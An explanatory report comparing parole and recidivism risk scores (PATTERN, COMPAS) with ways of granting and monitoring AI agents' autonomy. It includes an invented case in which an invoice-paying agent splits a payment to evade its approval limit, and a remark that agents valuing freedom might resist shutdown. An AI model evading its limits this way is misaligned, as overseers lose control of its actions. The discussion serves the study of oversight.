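# Parole, supervised release and recidivism risk scores as models for conditional AI autonomy

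## Conditional liberty for people and conditional autonomy for AI systems

Parole, probation and supervised release let people with criminal convictions live outside prison under certain conditions. An officer checks whether they comply, and a court or a board can send them to prison if they don't. Judges and parole boards often consult a risk score, a statistical estimate of the chance that someone will commit another crime. At the end of 2024, about 3.7 million adults in the United States were under one of these forms of supervision.

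Companies now face a similar decision about AI agents, which are software systems that use AI models to take actions such as sending messages, changing files or paying bills. Whoever runs an agent must decide how much it may do without a person's approval, how closely to monitor it, and when to withdraw its permissions. Criminal justice systems have long made such choices about people, and researchers have measured many of the results. It is unclear how much of that experience applies to AI agents.

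### Three forms of supervision

Probation is a sentence that a person serves in the community instead of in prison. Parole lets a person leave prison before the sentence ends and serve the rest in the community. *How Formerly Incarcerated People Envision Technologies for Prison Parole* (2026) defines parole as release that depends on "compliance with rules set by a parole board", and the same board usually decides whether to release the person.

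Supervised release, which is part of US federal law, is easy to confuse with parole because daily life under the two is much the same. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supervised Release (Parole)* (2015), parole replaces the rest of a prison term, whereas supervised release begins only after the person has served the full term. The court sets its length and conditions at sentencing.

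| | Who grants it | When | Relation to prison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probation | Sentencing judge | At sentencing | Instead of prison |
| Parole | Usually a parole board | During the prison term | Replaces the rest of the term |
| Supervised release | Federal judge | At sentencing, to start after prison | Follows the full term |

In all three, a technical violation is a breach of a condition, such as a missed appointment, that brings no new criminal charge, and revocation is the withdrawal of the conditional liberty, usually by return to prison.

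### From parole boards to fixed terms

For much of the twentieth century, American judges passed indeterminate sentences. The judge set a range or a maximum, and a parole board later decided when to release the prisoner. *The Federal Supervised Release System* (2014), a law school blog post, describes a similar federal system in which a defendant received a prison term and was considered for parole after serving the minimum. The board could therefore take account of years of conduct that the judge had never seen. But two people with similar crimes could serve very different terms, and neither could know the length in advance.

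Congress ended this arrangement for federal crimes with the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, which replaced parole with supervised release for crimes committed after November 1, 1987, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Supervised Release Toolkit*. That year's sentencing reforms aimed for greater "consistency, coherence, and certainty", according to the Department of Justice's brief in *United States v. Johnson*. Federal parole still applies to a few groups, including military prisoners and people who broke District of Columbia laws.

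Under the general statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Inclusion of a term of supervised release after imprisonment*, a court "may include" a term of supervised release, although other statutes require one for particular crimes. Official descriptions sometimes make supervised release sound automatic, and in practice most defendants do get it. The longer overview edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Supervised Release (Parole)* puts the share at 72.9% of people convicted of federal offences.

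The reform moved the main decision about supervision from the end of a prison term to the beginning. A judge who sets three years of supervision at sentencing has to predict what a person will need after a prison term that has not yet started. The blogger thinks the change went badly and calls supervised release "more of a leash" than a help to rehabilitation. That is an opinion, but supervision does create new ways to fail, which is a risk in any scheme of this kind.

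*Probation and Parole in the United States, 2024* (Kaeble, 2026), the latest annual count by the Bureau of Justice Statistics, counts 3,681,900 adults under supervision at the end of 2024, or 1 in 73 adult residents. Of these, 3,030,500 were on probation and 663,800 were on parole, which includes federal supervised release. About 12,450 people were on both. The total has fallen 24% since 2014. Agencies reported the type of exit for three-quarters of the people who left parole in 2024. Of those, 62% had completed their term and 29% had gone back to prison or jail, though the shares for all exits may differ.

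### One cycle, two cases

Supervision has the same five steps whatever its legal form. Someone assesses the person, grants them liberty under conditions, monitors them, responds to violations, and eventually discharges them. Two invented cases illustrate these steps for a person and for a piece of software.

Ray Dolan is 34 and has served four years of a six-year sentence for burglary, in a state that still has a parole board. The other case is an AI agent at a wholesale company that reads suppliers' invoices, matches them with orders and prepares payments in the company's accounting system.

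The board assesses Ray from a file: the burglary, his earlier convictions, his conduct in prison, his plans for housing and work, and a risk score. All of his recent conduct was under guard. The company assesses its agent by running it for a month on a copy of the accounts, then on real invoices with a clerk approving every payment. If a result looks odd, the company can run the same invoice through the agent a hundred times, but a board can't test a prisoner this way.

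Ray and the agent are then each granted limited freedom. Ray must report to his officer every two weeks, live at an approved address, keep a job and stay in the state. The agent may pay invoices of up to $2,000 to existing suppliers without prior approval, but it may not add a supplier or change anyone's bank details. The agent's permission is an autonomy grant, which is permission for an AI system to take a stated range of actions without prior approval, on conditions and subject to withdrawal.

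Ray's officer monitors him by visiting his home and sometimes testing him for drugs, and sees a small part of his week. The accounting system logs every step the agent takes, and a clerk reads a sample of the log each Friday. The company has far more data than the officer, but perhaps no more time to review it.

In the third month both break a rule. Ray moves to a night shift and misses two appointments, which is a technical violation. His officer can warn him, add conditions or ask for revocation. The agent receives an invoice for $3,400 and pays it in two parts of $1,700. The supplier is genuine, the goods arrived and the company has lost nothing, but the agent has evaded the payment limit. This is the closest software equivalent of a technical violation, because it breaks a condition without causing the harm the condition exists to prevent. The company can lower the cap, bring the clerk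 back for that supplier, or withdraw the permission altogether. It is an empirical question whether either breach predicts worse ones, and the answer for Ray may not hold for the agent.

The two cases differ in how supervision ends. Ray's sentence ends on a known date, when his officer closes the file, whereas the agent's supervision has no set end date. The company might go on reading samples for years, or gradually stop because it never finds a problem. The vendor may well replace the underlying model in the spring, and the company would then have to decide whether the old log is still relevant.

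### What an autonomy grant consists of

It is tempting to think that a more capable agent simply has more autonomy. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that the two are separate, and that autonomy is a design decision. They define it as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and sort it into five levels by the role left to the user:

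1. The user is an operator, who plans and drives the work while the agent helps on request.
2. The user is a collaborator, who shares the planning and the tasks and can take over at any time.
3. The user is a consultant. The agent leads, and asks for advice and preferences.
4. The user is an approver, who steps in only when the agent gets stuck or is about to do something consequential.
5. The user is an observer, who can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing else.

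The invoice agent, for example, kept the same software and abilities after its trial, during which a clerk approved every payment. Only the clerk's role changed, to something close to level 4.

Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention for an action and carry it out. In practice, that capacity depends heavily on the agent's tools. An agent with only a calculator may run unsupervised all day, with high autonomy and low agency. Whoever grants a system autonomy therefore has to decide at least two things, what the system can reach and how often a person checks on it. Parole conditions divide in roughly the same way, into limits on where Ray may go and duties to report.

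They propose autonomy certificates to make a grant visible to outsiders. A certificate states the highest level at which an agent may operate with one set of technical specifications (model, prompts, tools) in one environment. The developer gives a third party a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The third party, which could be a public body such as the UK AI Security Institute or a nonprofit AI evaluator such as METR, runs private tests, then either issues the certificate or asks for a revised agent or case. A new tool or environment can invalidate the certificate, and the developer must then repeat the procedure, though a small change may allow a quicker review.

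The proposed test for choosing a level is less convincing than the certificate. An agent first attempts benchmark tasks alone. If it misses a set success rate, a standby user offers approvals and rejections, then advice, then closer help, until the agent passes. The amount of help it needed determines its level, with level 5 for an agent that passes alone. This measures how much help the agent needs to finish the work, but gives little information about the harm it might do when working alone. A parole board using the same approach would consider whether a prisoner could manage on his own, but not whether he would reoffend.

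A certificate stays fixed until something about the agent changes, whereas *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes adjusting an agent's autonomy according to its record. The paper distinguishes reputation, a public and verifiable history of what an agent has done, from trust, the threshold a delegator sets for a given task. Under what it calls graduated authority, a low-trust agent works under caps on transaction value and mandatory oversight, while an agent with a strong reputation works with little intervention. An agent can hold standing permissions for routine tasks with reversible effects, but in areas such as healthcare it gets access only for the duration of the task, sometimes after a human has approved. If an agent's reputation score drops suddenly or a detector flags suspicious behaviour, an automatic circuit breaker immediately cancels access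 for that agent and for agents further down the chain of delegation.

They acknowledge that an agent can build a reputation by taking only easy, low-risk tasks. If an agent handled only $40 stationery invoices for six months, the wholesale company would learn very little about how it would handle a $40,000 one.

*Soei* (2026) proposes a more explicit ladder of autonomy for coding agents. On the lowest rung the agent only suggests code, and on the highest it merges and deploys code on its own within a policy that people have set. Each higher rung requires specified evidence, and the agent earns it separately for each class of task. The agent drops back automatically when a measured error rate crosses a threshold, for example after a model upgrade.

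None of these designs yet has the kind of outcome data that criminologists have for parole. A certificate resembles supervised release because someone fixes the terms before the agent has any history in the setting. Graduated authority and the ladder in *Soei* are closer to parole, where the decision comes only after there is a record. These comparisons are inferences that the designers do not make themselves.

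### What others have compared

No published work appears to set out parole or probation as a model for overseeing AI systems. Most work connecting the two fields concerns the use of AI to supervise parolees, through electronic monitoring, automated reporting and digital compliance checks. Any lessons from parole or probation for AI oversight are therefore mostly inference.

The closest legal comparison is in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, where Alexander and Simon (2026) ask what US law should do if a future AI system qualified as a person with rights and then looked dangerous. Their models are quarantine, involuntary commitment to hospital and pretrial detention. A trusted monitoring system would suspend the AI when set risk indicators appeared, and a board of humans and AI persons would then restore it or keep it suspended. The AI would have an appointed representative, the possibility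 of appeal and periodic reviews. Alexander and Simon suggest prison review boards as a possible template for the procedure, and they list COMPAS, a commercial recidivism score, among the "controversial precedents" for acting on a predicted risk. They say current language models do not meet their criteria for personhood, so the proposal does not cover the invoice agent. Quarantine still fits an AI system better than parole does, because it restrains people for what they might do and needs no finding of guilt.

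*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) takes its model from a band of hunters that shunned a member, Cephu, until he rejoined it. Under its proposal, other agents would narrow a rule-breaking agent's standing in proportion to the breach and restore it after a remedy. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) bases its ladder of warnings, rate limits, suspensions and bans on Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities govern shared resources. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) calls on criminologists to study AI agents, mainly because agents that interact with one another may produce unlawful behaviour. None of these papers bases its argument on conditional release.

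### The basic differences

Unlike a parolee, an AI agent has not been convicted of anything. Adults have liberty by default, so the state owes a parolee some procedure before taking his back. An agent starts with no access, so any grant of access needs justifying. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) proposes that a human must authorise each promotion to greater autonomy, while a step down requires no authorisation. This rule would be indefensible for people, but it seems sensible for software as long as nobody depends on a service that the step down would stop.

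Suspension also harms an AI agent much less than detention harms a person, if it harms the agent at all. Alexander and Simon point out that a detained person lives through the detention and loses that part of life, whereas an AI system can later resume from the same point if its weights and state are stored. A mistaken suspension mainly harms the people who wanted the work done.

Ray is one person, whereas an AI model, as Alexander and Simon note, has one fixed architecture and billions of short-lived, overlapping instances. A thousand copies of the invoice agent could gather more experience in a day than Ray's officer will see during Ray's whole parole, which makes a track record easier to build. But the copies share the same faults. If one splits invoices to get under a limit, the rest probably would too in the same situation, so withdrawing permission from that copy alone would not solve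 the problem. It is also unclear whether the track record belongs to the copy, the model, or the model together with its tools and instructions.

People also change slowly. Kaeble's figures imply an average stay on parole of about two years (663,800 people on parole divided by 329,800 exits in the year, assuming a steady population). After two years, Ray will still be recognisably the man the board assessed. Developers replace AI models within months, and the successor may behave differently under the same product name, which is why Feng and colleagues tie the certificate to a particular configuration. Rapid replacement also gives a model less time to build a long clean record.

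The last difference is that the threat of a sanction may not deter an AI agent. Part of the case for revoking parole is that the prospect of prison may keep people in line. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) observes that AI agents do not by default value money or personal freedom, so it is unclear how fines or incarceration would influence them. Making agents value their freedom could backfire by giving them a reason to resist being shut down. According to *Deliberative Curation*, sanctions can deter an agent that keeps a memory between tasks, or an attentive operator, but with an agent that has no memory they only contain the damage. In the invoice case, the wholesale company is the one with something to lose. It would notice a fine or a lost customer and could change the agent's instructions the same afternoon.

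## How recidivism scores are built and how well they predict

The risk score in Ray Dolan's parole file comes from an actuarial risk assessment, a calculation based on the recorded outcomes of people with similar characteristics. Insurers price a young driver's policy in much the same way, using how often similar drivers crash because they don't know how this one drives.

### Making a score

To build a recidivism score, a developer first chooses an outcome and a period, such as any new arrest within three years of release. The developer then collects the records of thousands of people who left prison at least three years ago and compares those who were arrested again with those who weren't. Facts more common among those arrested again, such as youth or a long criminal record, get points, with more points for stronger links. A clerk or a program adds up the points for each new prisoner. The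 developer divides the range of totals into bands such as low, medium and high.

Statistics can determine how many points to assign each fact about a prisoner, but not which outcome matters or where to set the cutoff for "low" risk. Moving that cutoff by a few points can change the treatment of thousands of prisoners whose records have stayed the same.

### From Burgess to PATTERN

Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, produced the best-known early table in 1928. He grouped 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois prisons by each of 21 facts, including type of offence and work record, and compared the groups' violation rates. A man got one point for each fact on which his group had violated parole less often than average. Of the men with 16 or more points, 1.5% had violated parole, against 76% of those with two to four points. Burgess tested the table on the same men he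 had used to build it, which makes a table look more accurate than it is.

The federal parole board began using the method routinely in the 1970s with the Salient Factor Score. The 1981 version had six items: earlier convictions, earlier spells in custody, age at the offence, recent time out of custody, whether the person was already under supervision, and heroin dependence. Totals ran from 0 to 10, and a higher total meant a lower predicted risk of reoffending. Examiners combined the total with the severity of the offence to find the usual range of time to serve.

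The Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), which the Canadian psychologists Don Andrews and James Bonta published in 1995, is much longer, with 54 items. Many concern things that can change, such as work, friends, drinking and attitudes, so the assessor has to interview the person as well as read their file. COMPAS, from the company Northpointe (now Equivant), uses a 137-item questionnaire and places each person on a scale from 1 to 10 relative to a reference group. The company keeps the weights secret, so defendants can't check how their scores were calculated.

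PATTERN, the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs, is easier to inspect because the Justice Department publishes its point values. Congress ordered such a tool in the First Step Act of 2018, and the Federal Bureau of Prisons began scoring its prisoners in January 2020. According to the National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021), the developers chose and weighted the factors using people who left federal prison in fiscal years 2009 to 2013, and tested the result on people who left in 2014 and 2015. Men and women each have one scale for any reoffending and another for violent reoffending. After a public consultation, the developers dropped age at first arrest and voluntary surrender, which they believed made racial disparities worse.

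FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows* reports that the Justice Department, in its 2025 list of AI systems, describes PATTERN as "agentic AI" in use since July 2025. The Bureau had already used PATTERN for more than five years by then, so the entry may refer to newer software around the tool. The published scales are lists of points that anyone can add up on paper.

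### A score worked out by hand

Ray is a state prisoner, so the Bureau would never score him, but his invented case shows how the points add up. The points below are for predicting any reoffending by men and come from the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024). Criminal history points are a federal measure of a person's earlier sentences.

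| Item | Ray | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 34 | 21 |
| Criminal history points | 5 | 16 |
| Current offence | Not violent | 0 |
| Education | High school diploma | −2 |
| Drug treatment | Needs it, has not completed it | 0 |
| Disciplinary reports | One minor report, two years ago | 1 |
| Programmes completed | Two | −6 |
| Work courses completed | One | −1 |
| All other items | None applies | 0 |
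| **Total** | | **29** |

Totals up to 5 are minimum risk, 6 to 39 low, 40 to 54 medium, and 55 or more high, so Ray is low risk. A man of 25 with the same record would have 43 points and be medium risk. Ray can do little about most of his total. Age and criminal history can supply 75 of the 109 points that a man can accumulate, whereas completing programmes takes off 12 at most.

The line between low and medium risk has the largest consequences. Eligible prisoners can earn ten days of credit for every 30 days of programmes, and those who stay at minimum or low risk can earn five more. Only prisoners at those two levels can qualify for early release under the scheme, according to WUNC's *Flaws plague a tool meant to help low-risk federal prisoners win early* (2022).

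The 2024 report followed 40,293 people who left federal prison between October 2018 and September 2019. It counted any new arrest or return to federal custody within three years as reoffending, apart from arrests for most traffic offences. The share who reoffended rose with each band on every scale:

| Risk band | Men, any reoffending | Women, any reoffending | Men, violent arrest | Women, violent arrest |
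|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 9.6% | 7.4% | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Low | 31.4% | 33.7% | 10.3% | 7.3% |
| Medium | 58.9% | 55.8% | 21.1% | 17.1% |
| High | 77.5% | 69.7% | 38.7% | 21.4% |

PATTERN clearly separates groups by risk, but its labels need careful interpretation. Nearly a third of the men labeled "low risk" had a new arrest or returned to federal custody, and most of those labeled "high risk" had no new arrest for violence.

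### AUC and calibration

Researchers usually summarize how well a tool predicts reoffending with its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender scored higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The National Institute of Justice found a three-year AUC of 0.775 for PATTERN's general scale for men. The three-year AUCs for PATTERN's other scales ranged from 0.745 to 0.776.

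Those figures use the last assessment before release. The first assessment was less predictive, at 0.739 on the men's general scale, so the later score holds some extra information about what people will do after release. Men's totals fell by 7.5 points on average between the two assessments, and 2.4 of those points came from getting older.

A parole board needs to know how likely one person is to reoffend, not which of two people is more likely to. That depends on calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed rates. If a tool is well calibrated, about 30% of the people it gives a 30% risk will reoffend. The AUC can't detect poor calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every percentage a tool produced would leave the AUC unchanged. Fazel, Burghart and colleagues point out in *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at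 sentencing* (2022) that a tool could in theory have a perfect AUC of 1 and still have the wrong cut-off for high risk.

Few researchers check calibration. Fazel and colleagues reviewed 36 validation studies and found that only two reported it. Both tested the Static-99, a scale for sexual reoffending. In a study of 17,455 men, the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were. In a study of 475 men, the ratio was 1.3, but this estimate was too uncertain to rule out good calibration.

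A tool can also lose its calibration without anyone changing it. *The key role of base rates* (2025), a Swiss meta-analysis, reports that recidivism has fallen in many countries over recent decades, so reoffending rates from an old sample may now be too high. It recommends relying mainly on a person's percentile rank and treating expected reoffending rates with caution. This avoids giving a parole board an outdated rate, but a percentile doesn't show whether the riskiest tenth of prisoners reoffend at 10% or at 80%.

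### Predictive value and rare events

A parole board is most likely to ask how many of the people a tool flags as risky go on to reoffend. Predictive value measures this, and it depends heavily on the base rate, the share of the whole group who reoffend.

Take 1,000 people leaving prison, of whom 5%, or 50, will reoffend violently. A tool has 70% sensitivity, which means it flags 70% of the people who will reoffend. It also has 70% specificity, which means it correctly leaves 70% of the others unflagged. The sum goes like this:

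- Of the 50 who will reoffend, the tool flags 35 and misses 15.
- Of the 950 who won't, the tool flags 30%, or 285.
- In all it flags 320 people, of whom 35 reoffend, or about 11%.

For each person it flags correctly, the tool flags about eight who would have committed no violent crime (false positives). The 15 people it misses are false negatives. Flagged people are still about twice as likely as average to reoffend (11% against 5%), and only 2% of the 680 unflagged people do. The tool is useful for finding people who need little supervision but poor at identifying dangerous people.

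Now suppose that 45% of the 1,000 reoffend, close to the rate for any reoffending in the PATTERN sample. The same tool flags 315 of the 450 reoffenders and 165 of the 550 others, so 66% of the people it flags reoffend. This percentage is higher than before only because the base rate is higher.

When reoffending is rare, a stricter cut-off makes a flag more likely to be correct, but the tool misses more reoffenders. Suppose the scores of reoffenders and non-reoffenders follow bell curves of equal width, and the builder raises the cut-off until only 5% of non-reoffenders score above it. In the example where 5% of people reoffend, the tool then flags about 62 people, 14 of whom reoffend. Its predictive value doubles to about 23%, but it now misses 36 of the 50 reoffenders.

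The published figures for real tools follow this pattern. *The key role of base rates* combined results for four instruments and modelled their predictive values with base rates from several countries and periods:

| Type of reoffending | Flagged people who reoffend | Unflagged people who do not |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 3–13% | 98.5–98.9% |
| Violence against a partner | 19–28% | 88–96% |
| Violent | 22–24% | 91–94% |
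| Any | 34–38% | 81% |

The four instruments had similar median AUCs, between 0.68 and 0.71, so the AUC does not reflect the gap between 3% and 38%. These are model results from only 24 of the 102 studies that the researchers analysed, because many of the others did not report enough data.

PATTERN's predictive values differ in the same way. If medium and high risk both count as flagged, 68% of flagged men reoffended in some way, but only 32% of those flagged on the violent scale had a new arrest for violence. Violent arrests were rarer among women, at 5.5% over three years. Only 18% of the women flagged for violence had one, and the scale missed 76% of the women who were arrested for violence. Rare misconduct by AI agents will be hard to flag accurately for the same reason.

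### How the tools do in independent tests

Fazel and colleagues reviewed 11 tools in common use at sentencing. They found 36 studies with 597,665 participants and excluded those that involved a tool's developers or had 500 or fewer participants. In the remaining 16 studies, AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. The LSI-R had the most evidence, with six studies and AUCs between 0.58 and 0.69. The highest pooled AUC was 0.73, for the Post Conviction Risk Assessment that federal probation officers use, but it came from only two studies.

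The developers' own studies tended to report higher figures, and so did small studies. The highest AUC for the Static-99 came from a study of fewer than 500 people that the tool's developers worked on. Developers can get higher figures without cheating, because they know exactly how to score the items, may pick a sample much like their original one, and may be less willing to publish a bad result. Only the developers had validated the Ohio Risk Assessment System and OASys, the tool used in England and Wales, and the reviewers found no eligible validation of the Indiana system.

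Fazel and colleagues are not entirely neutral, since Fazel helped to develop OxRec, one of the "better quality tools" with which they compare the LSI-R unfavourably. Fazel also led the 2016 study that reported OxRec's AUC of 0.76. The team rated 14 of the 16 larger independent studies as having a high risk of bias, but acknowledged that their checklist, which was designed for medicine, may be too strict for research on crime.

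COMPAS, the best known of these tools, has little independent evidence behind it. The review found three studies: one by Northpointe's own researchers, one with only 276 participants, and one from 2010 that followed 25,009 parolees for two years. No large independent validation seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026.

The VRAG-R is a scale for violent reoffending that its developers revised in 2013. *A Systematic Review of the Predictive Validity of the VRAG-R* (Au, Naeem and colleagues, 2026) pooled 15 studies with 3,932 participants, most of them white men. The AUC was 0.72 for violent reoffending, 0.71 for any reoffending and 0.65 for sexual reoffending. Neither of the two studies of violence inside institutions found that the scale predicted it, although the original VRAG had predicted such violence. Au and colleagues rated every study as having a high risk of bias and could not pool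 results on calibration because too few studies reported it.

Researchers use different labels for an AUC of 0.72. The VRAG's developers call 0.71 or more "high", and the National Institute of Justice uses almost the same threshold to call PATTERN a "strong" predictor. Au and colleagues call similar figures "acceptable". Fazel and colleagues decline to use such thresholds because they vary from study to study, and describe the evidence for sentencing tools as "poor to moderate". These labels are best ignored because the figures they describe hardly differ.

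### Errors that the AUC did not reveal

The Justice Department rushed the first version of PATTERN to meet a deadline from Congress, WUNC reported. In 2020 the National Institute of Justice hired two researchers, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, to check it. They found that the developers had coded and specified some factors wrongly. When they corrected the data and reran the models, 37 of the 60 weights changed. The new weights would have moved about 11% of men and 10% of women in federal prison to another risk level, and more than 4% across the line that determines how much credit they can earn.

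The tool also contained typing errors. On the men's violence scale, for example, the scoring sheet gave 0, 2, 4 and 6 points for the time since a serious disciplinary report instead of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The Bureau had to reassess 1,745 people whose risk levels were affected by such mistakes. It then compared the levels staff had calculated by hand with those from a computer program for everyone in custody on November 28, 2020. The two differed for more than 20% of prisoners, according to the 2021 report by the National Institute of Justice. WUNC reported that about 14,000 people were in the wrong category. *Written Testimony* (2022), given to the House of Representatives in January 2022, lists four versions of the tool. The corrected weights took effect that April.

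The AUC had barely changed: it was 0.77 to 0.79 with the faulty weights and 0.75 to 0.79 with the corrected ones. If most of the factors are weighted in the right direction, quite different sets of weights rank a large group almost equally well. That is reassuring about the method, but a good AUC can't show that a particular prisoner's score is right. The yearly tests would also have missed the staff's mistakes, because they use scores that researchers calculate from the records. The Bureau has since automated the scoring.

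Hester and Labrecque helped rebuild PATTERN's weights and have tested the tool since. They did not create PATTERN, but by the standard of Fazel and colleagues they are hardly independent of the current version. They also published a journal article on the subject with Gwinn, *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2025). In January 2026 the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA* page listed no revalidation of PATTERN after August 2024.

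### Scores against ordinary people

A weak score may still be the best guide available, so it matters how well people predict without one. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, 2018) tested this using records of 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, taken from the data that the news organisation ProPublica had used to accuse COMPAS of racial bias. Each of 400 people recruited online read short descriptions of 50 defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. The descriptions gave sex, age, current charge and earlier record, but not race. After every answer, participants learned whether they were correct.

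Individual participants were right about 62% of the time on average. When Dressel and Farid pooled the answers of the 20 people who had judged each defendant, the majority was right in 67% of cases, against 65% for COMPAS. They also fitted a simple statistical model that used only age and the number of earlier convictions. It was right about 67% of the time, so the 137-item COMPAS questionnaire gave no visible gain in accuracy.

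Lin, Jung, Goel and Skeem (2020), in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result under the same conditions. But those conditions favoured the humans, because participants found out a few seconds after each decision whether it was right. Judges don't get this feedback, which can teach participants how often people in the sample reoffend. When Lin and colleagues removed it, the algorithms predicted better than people. The algorithms also did better on the three other data sets the team tried, and when both had more facts about each defendant.

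The widest gap was in predicting violent crime without feedback, where COMPAS was right nearly 90% of the time and people about 60%. But only about 11% of the defendants had committed a new violent offence, so someone who predicted "no" for everybody would have been right 89% of the time. The participants' main mistake was probably expecting far too much violence, and knowing the base rate would have corrected most of it.

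The replication weakens the claim that untrained people match the algorithms, but not the result for the two-factor model. That model is also an algorithm, and it is simple enough for a defendant to check. PATTERN is close to such a formula, since most of its points come from age and criminal history. Those two factors seem to provide most of the information these records contain about future arrests. Beyond prediction, more complex tools may still help an officer decide what kind of help someone needs.

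### What the outcome data leave out

All these accuracy figures compare a score with a recorded outcome, which is an imperfect measure of crime. PATTERN's developers used arrests. Police never solve most burglaries, so someone who commits many of them may count as a success, and an innocent person who is arrested counts as a failure. If police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, their residents will also appear more dangerous than they are. PATTERN's general measure also includes any return to federal custody, which can result from a technical violation alone, so the score may partly predict who will break the rules of supervision or whose officer will report a violation.

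Other studies use convictions or new prison terms, which exclude some false accusations but miss more real crimes. Scores are hard to compare when studies measure recidivism differently, and poor records make it harder. Fazel and colleagues found that 10 of the 16 larger independent studies had data on new offences only from the state where the person had been released. They would have recorded no new offence for a man released in Ohio who robbed a shop in Kentucky. The Bureau of Prisons is working with the University of California, Berkeley, on a measure based on convictions, but the National Institute of Justice could not say in 2024 when it would be ready.

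The other fault is harder to repair, because nobody can observe whether a prisoner who is still inside would have reoffended if released. Suppose 100 prisoners have the same high score. A board releases 20 of them for reasons that the score doesn't cover, such as a sober relative who can house them, and eight of the 20 reoffend. A researcher using these records will put the risk at that score at 40%, though the other 80 might have reoffended at twice that rate. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this fault its usual name. Burgess's table had the same problem, since a board had chosen to parole all 3,000 of his men.

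Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial remedy that relies on some judges being more lenient than others. If cases reach judges more or less at random, a researcher can start with the people released by the most lenient judge and remove those the score rates riskiest until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge. The researcher then compares the crime rate of those who remain with that of the people the stricter judge released. This method requires a lenient judge with many cases, and it provides no information about the people whom even that judge would have kept in custody.

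PATTERN probably suffers less from selective labels than a parole score does. Most federal prisoners now serve fixed terms, and their release dates depend little on anyone's opinion of their risk, so the data include both dangerous and safe people. The 2024 sample excluded people with an active detainer, which is a request from another authority to hold them or hand them over.

PATTERN's use will complicate later tests of its accuracy. The people in the 2024 sample left prison before the Bureau began scoring anyone, so the tool could not have affected their outcomes. Some people released from January 2020 onward may have left earlier because of a low score, or lost the chance to leave early because of a high one. The pandemic also changed who left prison and may have changed whom the police arrested, so it will be difficult to tell whether any shift in accuracy comes from the tool's use or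 from the pandemic.

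## Why risk scores make different errors for different groups

A risk tool can be about equally accurate for two groups and still make different mistakes in each, flagging too many people in one and missing too many in the other. Much of the research on this problem goes back to a dispute over COMPAS that began in 2016.

### ProPublica's analysis

ProPublica based its accusation of racial bias on records from Broward County, Florida, which used COMPAS mainly to help decide whether to hold people before trial. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, its reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014 and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched these people by name and date of birth to court records up to April 1, 2016, and found wrong matches in about 4% of a sample of 400 cases. Anyone arrested again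 within two years counted as a reoffender, unless the arrest was for a minor matter such as a traffic ticket.

COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica treated medium and high scores together as a flag and tried to exclude people with less than two years of records, which left 7,214 defendants. These are its results for Black and white defendants:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
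|---|---|---|
| Flagged, arrested again | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, not arrested again | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, arrested again | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, not arrested again | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive value of a flag | 63% | 59% |

The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flagged as high risk, and the false negative rate is the share of reoffenders whom it did not flag. COMPAS flagged Black non-reoffenders at almost twice the rate of white ones, and it failed to flag white reoffenders far more often than Black ones. ProPublica gave an example of each error. COMPAS rated Brisha Borden, a Black teenager, high risk, and she faced no new charges. It rated Vernon Prater, a white man, low risk, and he later got eight years in prison for a warehouse burglary.

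The gap in false flags remained when ProPublica raised the cutoff, which some critics thought was too low. With only scores of 8 to 10 counted as a flag, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely flagged. Differences in age and criminal record explain only part of the gap. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that, among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After she allowed for age, sex, earlier offences and the current charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

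### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the tool treated the races alike, citing the last row of the table. Of the people COMPAS flagged, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended, so a flag meant roughly the same thing for both groups. This standard is called predictive parity. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) checked calibration by comparing the two groups' reoffending rates at each score. At a score of seven, 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants reoffended.

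ProPublica and Northpointe both calculated correctly, but ProPublica measured how COMPAS had labelled people who did or did not reoffend, whereas Northpointe measured how often people with each label reoffended. A judge knows the label but not whether the defendant will reoffend, so Northpointe's figure is more useful in court. For a defendant who will never commit another crime, the chance of being labelled high risk anyway matters more.

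### A mistake in the data

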